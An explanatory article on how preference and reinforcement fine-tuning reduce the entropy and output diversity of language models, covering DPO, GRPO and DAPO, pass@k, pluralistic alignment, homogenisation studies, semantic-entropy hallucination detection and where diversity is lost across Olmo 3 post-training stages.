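# Entropy and diversity-preserving objectives in preference and reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

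## What do entropy, diversity and fine-tuning mean for a language model?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict the next word on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, or train it further on a narrower signal, such as people's judgments of which reply is better or a program's check of whether an answer is right. Fine-tuning makes models more useful and accurate, but it also tends to make their outputs more alike, so a hundred replies to one prompt contain fewer different answers, phrasings or lines of reasoning than before. Researchers often track this change with entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, and many recent training methods are designed to slow its decline.

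### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it takes the prompt and everything written so far and computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(v \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $\tau$ is the temperature. A sampler draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats until the response ends.

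The temperature divides the logits before the softmax. Take three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 they become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 they become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. The ranking of the tokens stays the same at every temperature, so a high temperature spreads the samples out without directing them toward any particular alternative. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of exploration as broad but undirected.

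Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by trial and reward, has its own terms for the same process. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The policy, written $\pi$, is the model viewed as a probability distribution over next tokens, and so over whole responses. A rollout is a complete response the policy produces during training. Its probability is the product of its token probabilities, so any particular long response is very improbable. For example, a response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about $10^{-23}$.

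### Token entropy and sequence entropy

Token entropy measures the uncertainty of a single next-token distribution:

$$H(s) = -\sum_v \pi(v \mid s)\,\log \pi(v \mid s)$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose only four tokens are possible. If each has probability 0.25, the distribution is flat and its entropy is $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats. If one token has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 nats. A policy that is certain of its next token has entropy zero.

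Sequence entropy applies the same formula to whole responses, summing over every response the policy could write, which is infeasible to compute directly. But the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and *AEM* (2026) uses this to prove that sequence entropy equals the expected sum of the token entropies along a sampled response. Training logs usually show the average token entropy instead, which divides the sum of a response's token entropies by its length. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, point out that both quantities are often called "policy entropy".

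Dividing by length makes average token entropy depend on how long the solutions are. For example, a policy might solve a geometry problem in 100 tokens, where the first token commits it to algebra or to a diagram, with probability one half each, and the other 99 follow with certainty. Its sequence entropy is 0.69 nats and its average token entropy is 0.0069 nats. If training makes both solutions twice as long without adding new choices, the average halves, although the policy still has the same two solutions.

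Neither token entropy nor sequence entropy depends on the quality of the responses. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, note that only a complete response can be correct or incorrect, so a policy can keep its token entropy high by varying locally plausible tokens that lead to wrong answers. Sequence entropy is measured over complete responses, but it doesn't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones, and far more of the possible responses are incorrect.

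### Fine-tuning on preferences

In preference fine-tuning, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The usual statistical model of these judgments, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a hidden score $r$ and sets the probability that the first response wins at $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, then proceeds in two stages. Developers fit a separate network, the reward model, to the comparisons. They then train the policy to maximise

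$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response sampled from the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which this stage of training starts. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

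Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it maintains variety by preventing a collapse onto single high-reward answers. They also showed how to do without the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

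Taking logarithms gives the reward as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves the policy and the reference model alone, for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

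This is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the preferred response 148 times likelier than under the reference model and the rejected one 148 times less likely. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order get the largest updates. The formula includes only the two responses in the pair, not other good responses to the same prompt.

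### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

For mathematics and code, a program called a verifier can often replace the human judge. It checks the final answer, or runs the code against tests, and returns a reward, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its most common algorithms derive from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, originally with a learned reward model.

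GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and scores each of them. The advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward $r_i$ relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the earlier standard, estimated a baseline with a second network about the size of the policy, and GRPO replaces that network with the group mean.

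If four rollouts have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct rollout, including incidental phrasing and any detours, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three. If two of the four were correct, each correct rollout would have an advantage of +1, whether the two used the same method or different ones.

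When all four rewards are equal, each one equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The group then adds nothing to the reward part of the gradient, whether the policy always solves the prompt or never does. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples more prompts to fill the batch.

The advantages then enter the objective that GRPO maximises. Token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes

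$$J_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The full objective averages these contributions over the tokens of each rollout, then over the $G$ rollouts in the group, then over prompts. The probability ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled the rollout. The ratio equals 1 before any update, and raising it increases the objective when the advantage is positive.

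The clip function limits that incentive. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. The contribution of a token with advantage +1.73 grows until its ratio reaches 1.2, then stays at 2.08, where the gradient is zero. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient becomes zero once the ratio drops below 0.8. The minimum makes the limit one-sided. If other updates have halved the probability of a token from a good rollout, the unclipped term is smaller, so the gradient still pushes that probability back up.

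Clipping can take effect only after the policy has changed from the version that produced the rollouts. The DeepSeekMath run made a single update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping never applied. The DAPO run made 16 updates per batch, and all but the first were off-policy, meaning they used rollouts from an earlier version of the policy. DAPO also sets the ratio's upper bound further from 1 than its lower bound, to keep entropy from falling.

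The last term is again a KL penalty, here estimated token by token. DeepSeekMath used a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.04. DAPO drops the term, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

The standard scores for such models depend on how many attempts they get. Pass@1 is the probability that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ is. The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to measure the success rate $\hat{p}$ and compute $1-(1-\hat{p})^k$, but this is biased. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the unbiased estimator that most later work uses. Draw $n$ samples, at least $k$ of them, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

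$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

for each problem, then average over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and $k = 5$, it is 56/252 and pass@5 is 0.78. The naive formula gives 0.67.

Two models can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@k. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@k of 50% for every $k$. A model that solves every problem half of the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9%. Variety among the samples helps only when there are several attempts, which affects the best sampling temperature. For one model of 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

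Pass@k measures variety only indirectly, because it rises when individual answers become more accurate, even if every correct answer uses the same method.

### Wording, answers and strategies

"Diversity" has at least three meanings in this literature. Samples can differ in their wording, their final answers, or the strategies that lead to those answers, and one kind of diversity can increase while another decreases. A mode is a group of responses that share an answer or a strategy, depending on which a researcher is counting.

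The geometry example shows how misleading entropy can be as a measure of strategy diversity. The policy with two strategies had a sequence entropy of 0.69 nats. A policy that always uses the algebraic solution, but chooses between two synonyms at ten places in the text, independently and with equal probability, can write 1,024 different responses. Its sequence entropy is 6.93 nats, ten times higher, although it has only one strategy.

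Yu and colleagues split the sequence entropy of correct and validly reasoned responses exactly into the entropy of the choice of strategy plus the average entropy of the wording within each strategy. Raising $e$ to the power of the strategy entropy gives an effective number of modes. Two strategies used equally often count as 2, and a split of 90 to 10 counts as 1.4. The hard part is deciding whether two solutions share a strategy, and in practice another model makes that decision.

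Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, measured all three kinds of variety before and after DAPO training of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They measured variety in wording by the share of distinct 4-grams (runs of four consecutive units of text). They measured variety in strategy by grouping solutions with a classifier that judges whether two mathematical solutions take the same approach, then counting the clusters per sample. The diversity figures come from AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

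| Measure | Before | After DAPO | After DAPO, four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, mean of five benchmarks | 43.4% | 45.6% | 47.3% |
| Average token entropy | 0.237 | 0.251 | 0.265 |
| Distinct 4-grams, share of total | 0.311 | 0.308 | 0.302 |
| Distinct final answers per problem | 8.94 | 8.50 | 8.46 |
| Distinct approaches per sample | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.091 |

The changes are small, and 30 problems on one small model would be weak evidence alone, but token entropy rose while every direct count of variety fell. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found a much wider gap in larger training runs. They sampled 32 responses per question and computed the entropy of the final answers. In the DAPO-32B model, average token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61, equivalent to going from about five equally likely answers to fewer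 than two. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 61.3%. In ProRL, a model whose training did include a KL penalty, though with periodic resets of the reference model, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% as answer entropy halved from 1.30 to 0.66.

Some of this narrowing comes from improvement, since a competition problem has one right answer and a model that finds it more often will give fewer different answers. Improvement cannot explain all of it, because *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports the same fall in answer entropy, over 256 responses per question, on questions that the original model almost never got right. On those questions, training often concentrated the samples on a wrong answer, which made an occasional correct one harder to find. In many runs token entropy also falls, sometimes early in training. Researchers use the term "entropy collapse" for a fast fall towards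 zero. Diversity collapse is the loss of distinct answers, strategies or styles among the samples, and it can happen while token entropy rises, as it did in DAPO-32B. The training score keeps improving in both cases, so someone who looks only at that score will not see that the samples are becoming more alike.

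## Why does it matter that a model's outputs stay varied?

In mathematics and code, varied outputs make it possible for a later attempt to succeed where earlier ones failed, and they provide other solutions for training to reinforce. But people also ask language models for opinions, stories and facts that no verifier checks, and millions of them ask the same few models. Similar outputs then have drawbacks that benchmark scores don't measure, although developers should want similar outputs for some prompts.

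### Contested questions

*Pluralistic alignment* is the aim of making a model serve people who disagree with each other. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three types. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, which it can do in a single response. A steerable model faithfully takes on a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives different answers across samples, in the same proportions as a target population would.

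Suppose a town is debating whether to close its main street to cars. Sixty per cent of residents favour closure, 30% oppose it and 10% want it only at weekends. An Overton-pluralistic model could give every resident the same summary of all three positions, so its sequence entropy could be zero. A distributionally pluralistic model would argue for closure in 60% of its replies, against it in 30% and for weekend closure in 10%. Someone who wants advice and will read only one reply is probably better off with the summary, but a researcher who uses the model to simulate survey respondents needs the distribution.

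*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) reviews the literature and reports that current models tend to combine views in one answer rather than give different answers across samples. Less variety between samples therefore doesn't prove that minority views have disappeared, since they may now appear within each response.

A varied model can also misrepresent the population. The town's opinions have an entropy of 0.90 nats. A model that argues for weekend closure 60% of the time and for full closure 10% of the time has the same entropy, but half of its answers would have to change to match the town. Only 40% would have to change for a model that always gives the majority view. Maximizing entropy would also misrepresent the town, because it gives each position a third of the replies and more than triples the weight of the smallest group.

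Researchers compare models' answers with survey data, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA as two widely used benchmarks for this. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared models playing people from different cultures with human respondents. The spread of the models' answers differed from the human spread for every persona and, surprisingly, differed most for the American one. The models' answers also correlated more strongly with each other (0.72) than with people's (0.47).

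Preference fine-tuning relies on reward models, which may handle disagreement badly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human judgments on each of 750 responses and 500 pairs of responses, then compared them with the scores of reward models and other automated judges. Agreement with the average human rating dropped where people rated responses about equally or disagreed strongly. Some of that drop comes from the comparison itself, because responses with nearly equal human scores leave little variation to correlate with. Even so, if people like two answers equally and the reward model prefers one, training will favour that one.

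### Homogenised culture

Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot logs and sampled 50 responses to each request from each of 25 models, at temperature 1. They used an embedding model to turn each response into a vector, and measured the similarity of two responses by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among the model's responses exceeded 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues call this the "Artificial Hivemind", and it suggests that combining several models adds less variety than one might hope.

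Responses to unrelated requests have similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but that is too low a baseline for judging a score of 0.8, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer baseline in the original study's data. They paired responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original study's sampling settings. The stricter comparison still shows some convergence, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

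Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 90% of the original responses to a request for a metaphor involving time used a river. People have compared time to a river for millennia, so that figure means little without a human baseline.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw et al., 2026) compared how similar models' answers and people's answers were, using 390 prompts in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered. Across 23 open-weight models, repeated answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.657 for answers from two different people. The last two figures are the fairest comparison, and the gap between them held in every language except Basque. There were only about three human answers per prompt, and the models wrote four times as much as the people. But length doesn't explain the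 repetition within a model. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and counted shared four-character strings, one model's answers still overlapped about twice as much as different people's.

D K and Hatzel (2026) found in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* that stories from ten models resembled each other more than human stories did, according to both human judges and automatic methods. Wenger and Kenett, cited in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), found a similar result on standard creativity tests after controlling for the structure of the responses.

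It is less clear whether better prompts would fix this. D K and Hatzel found that neither raising the temperature nor telling models what to avoid helped much. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for unexpected metaphors, the embeddings spread out and the most common idea appeared less often, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

All of these studies examined finished models, so they can't show how much of the sameness came from fine-tuning. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Padmakumar and He that comes closer to showing this. People wrote argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, which was tuned on human feedback. The essays written with InstructGPT were less diverse than those written with the base model.

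More recent assistants reduce the variety of ideas less than the debate might suggest. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) analysed short essays by 247 people who wrote alone, with GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, or with both models in different roles. Using one assistant raised essay quality by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. It also raised the similarity of ideas across writers from 0.735 to 0.748, a small but statistically significant increase. With two assistants, similarity was 0.737, but the difference between using one and two could be chance (p = 0.065).

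The effect is much larger when a model does all the writing. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had stories planned, drafted, reviewed and revised by people, by a model, or by a mix of the two. Readers rated the all-AI stories as more creative than the all-human ones (5.10 against 4.35 out of 7), but the AI stories were far less diverse (0.19 against 0.53, measured as one minus average similarity). Having a person write only the plan restored some of the diversity without lowering the creativity ratings. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old.

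These experiments lasted minutes, so they provide little evidence for or against the larger fear that years of exposure will narrow how people think. The evidence that models resemble one another more than people do is considerably stronger.

### Detecting errors by asking again

Variety also helps people tell when a model's answer is a guess. If someone asks for the capital of Canada ten times and gets Ottawa every time, the model has probably learned the answer. If they get Toronto five times, Montreal three times and Vancouver twice, it probably hasn't.

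*Semantic entropy* measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. A second model groups the answers, putting two together if each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers, in bits (base-2 logarithms) instead of nats. Ten versions of "Ottawa" score 0 even if they are worded differently, and the mixture of wrong cities scores 1.49 bits. A high score indicates a likely hallucination, meaning a plausible but false answer.

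But ten answers of "Toronto" also score 0, so the method can't distinguish a consistently correct model from one that makes the same mistake every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave ten identical answers in about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Reinforcement learning could make such cases more common, because it sometimes concentrates the samples on a wrong answer, and entropy collapse can leave a model overconfident.

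The proposed remedy is to fine-tune for variety. In the supervised version, the model learns from several wordings of each correct answer. In the DPO version, the preferred response is a list of differently worded correct answers, and the rejected response is a repetitive list. Both versions teach variety in wording only, yet semantic entropy rose more on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right. A plausible explanation is that a model that knows the answer can reword it without changing its meaning, while a model that is guessing ends up giving a different answer.

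The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Detection is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Training | Detection | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.778 | 69.3% |
| Ordinary supervised | 0.775 | 55.5% |
| Varied supervised | 0.807 | 60.8% |
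| Varied DPO | 0.816 | 69.5% |

Supervised training lowered accuracy with or without variety, while DPO improved detection without lowering accuracy. For Mistral-7B, however, varied DPO slightly worsened detection on SQuAD. On NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, varied supervised training cut the share of hallucinations that escaped detection from 33.7% to 19.0%, at a threshold that left 80% of correct answers unflagged. The method is less reliable when a question has several valid answers, because a model that gives different correct ones looks uncertain.

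### Where variation is an error

If someone asks for the capital of France, any variation in the answer is a mistake. Dhingra extends the point to safety, where a model should refuse a dangerous request however the user phrases it, and to medicine, law and finance, where professional standards limit which answers are acceptable. Businesses often want reproducible answers so that two customers who ask the same question are told the same policy.

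This argument is stronger at scale, because extra samples raise the chance of at least one harmful response just as they raise pass@k. If each response has a one-in-a-million risk of being harmful, that chance is 63% over a million independent queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can therefore look safe in a small test but fail in deployment.

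Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, compared greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at every step, with repeated sampling on 313 harmful requests. They did not try to bypass the models' safety training. Between one greedy response per request and 10,000 samples at temperature 1, the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. An automated judge labelled the responses, so some of the increase could be false positives. With 10,000 samples per request, a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests even if no response were harmful. Olmo's much lower total suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

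This is a strong argument against leaving probability on harmful responses, but a weaker one against variety in general, since a model can word its refusals in many ways without becoming more dangerous. Concentrating probability on fewer responses doesn't guarantee safety either. Llama-3.2-1B gave a harmful greedy response to 16.6% of the requests, and making it more consistent would make those failures more reliable. Angell and colleagues didn't compare models with and without diversity training, so their results don't show that such training increases harm. However, the results do show that an objective that spreads probability indiscriminately could be dangerous, because even a small increase in the probability of a rare harmful response matters when a model answers many requests.

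### Which prompts call for variety?

In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort prompts by what a user would consider a meaningful difference between two responses.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The choice of correct answer |
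| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors 196 has | The strategy, but not the answer |
| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The strategy |
| Encyclopedic question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Tone, genre, plot and similar elements |
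| Advice or opinion | A gift for Mother's Day | The view or suggestion |

In a small study, Jain and colleagues asked 22 people whether pairs of responses differed meaningfully. Automated judges that used these categories matched the majority view better than embedding similarity did, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 against 0.78. This supports using the categories to measure variety, but it doesn't show that users want variety, because participants judged only whether the responses differed.

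The table omits dangerous requests, for which the model should always refuse and can safely vary only the wording. Many prompts also combine several demands, as in Dhingra's example of a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The drug interactions and safe doses should be the same in every response, but the range of treatments offered should be wide. An objective that raises entropy equally on every token would make the doses vary as well as the treatments.

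## When in post-training is variety lost, and how is the loss measured?

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, followed by preference fine-tuning, often by DPO, and then reinforcement learning. Researchers have blamed each stage for the loss of variety. They disagree partly because they studied models trained on different data and measured variety in different ways.

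### What the measures count

Most measures start from a set of responses to one prompt, often 16 of them.

Lexical measures count different words and phrases. A common one, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), divides the number of different n-grams in a set of responses by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would produce. This corrects for length, because longer responses contain more different n-grams by chance. But EAD rises when a model rewords the same idea, and it falls when a single response repeats itself, even if the responses have nothing in common.

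Embedding distance is one minus the average cosine similarity between responses. It is less sensitive to wording, but it has no natural unit: as the metaphors for time showed, different ideas can still have a similarity of about 0.7. The Vendi score converts the similarities into an "effective number" of responses. It divides the matrix of similarities among $K$ responses by $K$, takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and computes

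$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi score of $K$ responses is 1 if they are all identical and $K$ if they are all unrelated. Suppose 16 responses consist of eight copies each of two ideas whose similarity is 0.7. The eigenvalues are 0.85 and 0.15, so the score is 1.5, although there are two ideas. Vendi scores are useful for comparing models but shouldn't be read as counts of distinct ideas.

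When answers are short, a simpler measure of variety is the number of distinct final answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning lowered this number even on questions the model had not yet solved. The count doesn't capture different ways of reaching the same answer, and a model that guesses wildly scores well on it.

For longer answers, the measured loss of variety depends on how the answers are grouped. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and grouped answers that shared enough two-word sequences. Qwen3-14B averaged 9.26 groups before post-training and 3.58 after it. This rule can put two wordings of the same claim in different groups, so some of the drop may be in phrasing rather than content.

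The effective number of modes, $e$ to the power of the strategy entropy, comes closest to what people usually mean by variety, but it gives little weight to rare strategies. Four strategies with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% count as only 1.2 effective modes, although 500 attempts would almost certainly include all four.

### Which part of the entropy falls?

None of these measures, applied to all of a model's responses, shows whether training removed mistakes or good alternatives. Yu and colleagues address this by splitting sequence entropy according to whether the response is correct. If $p$ is the probability of a correct response, then

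$$H = h(p) + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}} + p\,H_{\text{right}}$$

The first term, $h(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, is the uncertainty about whether the response will be correct. $H_{\text{wrong}}$ and $H_{\text{right}}$ are the entropies among the wrong and the correct responses. The equation is exact because every response is either correct or wrong. $H_{\text{right}}$ splits further into the strategy and wording parts introduced earlier. The full version also separates correct answers reached by valid reasoning from those reached by luck through a flawed argument.

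Suppose a policy has eight equally likely responses, four right and four wrong. Its entropy is $\log 8$, or 2.08 nats. The table compares three ways training could change the policy, with each part already multiplied by its weight.

| Responses that remain | Right or wrong | Among wrong | Among right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four right, four wrong | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| Four right | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
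| Two right, two wrong | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.39 |
| One right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing all the errors leaves every correct response and an entropy of 1.39 nats. Removing half the errors and half the correct responses also leaves 1.39 nats, but the policy is no more accurate than before and has lost two correct responses. If the policy keeps only a single correct response, it is perfectly accurate but has no useful variety.

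The same problem arises among the correct responses. If the four correct ones are two strategies in two wordings each, half of their 1.39 nats of entropy comes from strategy and half from wording. The entropy would fall to 0.69 nats whether training removed one strategy or one wording of each strategy.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six reinforcement-learning methods, and compared the effective number of correct strategies before and after training. The number fell in every model they could score. The 3B models kept 83.7% to 99.9% of the original number, and the 7B models kept 85.9% to 96.2%. With plain GRPO, the 3B model kept 94.2% and the 7B model kept 89.6%.

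These mild-looking percentage losses are hard to interpret without the starting number of strategies, because the effective number can't fall below 1. A model that began with 1.2 strategies would still keep 83% after a complete collapse. Each result comes from a single training run, and all the models are from one family. Models that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, but with five or six trained models at each size, this is only suggestive.

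The experiments also show a problem with using average token entropy to measure variety. For all 12 models, average token entropy was higher in failed responses than in correct ones. The difference remained when Yu and colleagues compared right and wrong responses to the same questions, though for two models it could have been chance. A model's average token entropy can therefore fall because it fails less often, even if its correct responses are as varied as before.

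### Following one model family through its stages

Early work concentrated on reinforcement learning. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Reinforcement learning made summaries of the same post much more alike in wording and in embedding distance. A third measure, which checks whether responses contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Strengthening the KL penalty reduced variety further, although the penalty might be expected to preserve it. The comparison started from the imitation-trained model, so it couldn't show how much variety imitation had already removed.

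Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, started earlier, from the pretrained model. They used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released the checkpoint after every stage, and compared three lineages with 7 billion parameters:

- Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
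- Instruct started from Think's supervised checkpoint and learned from about 2.2 million further examples from more varied sources, with the reasoning removed. It then went through the same two later stages.
- RL-Zero skipped imitation and DPO, and applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. They measured the variety of the final responses, excluding the reasoning, using EAD, embedding distance, the Vendi score and a measure of contradiction. The table shows the average change in embedding distance as a percentage of the pretrained model's embedding distance.

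| Lineage | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came during imitation, while Instruct lost a large further share during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data: two teachers write in a narrow range of ways, and once a model has copied them, DPO has little variety left to remove. This explanation is plausible, but the lineages also differ in other ways, and nobody varied only the teachers.

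Instruct's first figure is relative to the pretrained model, but its supervised training began from the Think checkpoint, which had only 38% of the pretrained model's diversity left. That training raised the share to 62%, so supervised training can evidently widen a model's outputs as well as narrow them.

RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because the RL-Zero models hardly improved on the pretrained model and so had less opportunity to lose diversity. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they answered 50% to 61% correctly, against 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for Think. In the Instruct lineage, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the pretrained model's diversity on the same problems.

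Other model families show a similar pattern, though not always. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that the diversity of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models fell from 45.4% before post-training to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found a decline at every stage of OLMo-2-7B, using a measure that needs no embeddings. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Differences in the supervised fine-tuning data could explain much of this disagreement.

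Whether post-training appears to reduce variety also depends on the measure. On story prompts, Think's embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, which suggests less varied stories, while its EAD, which is based on n-grams, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, which suggests more varied ones.

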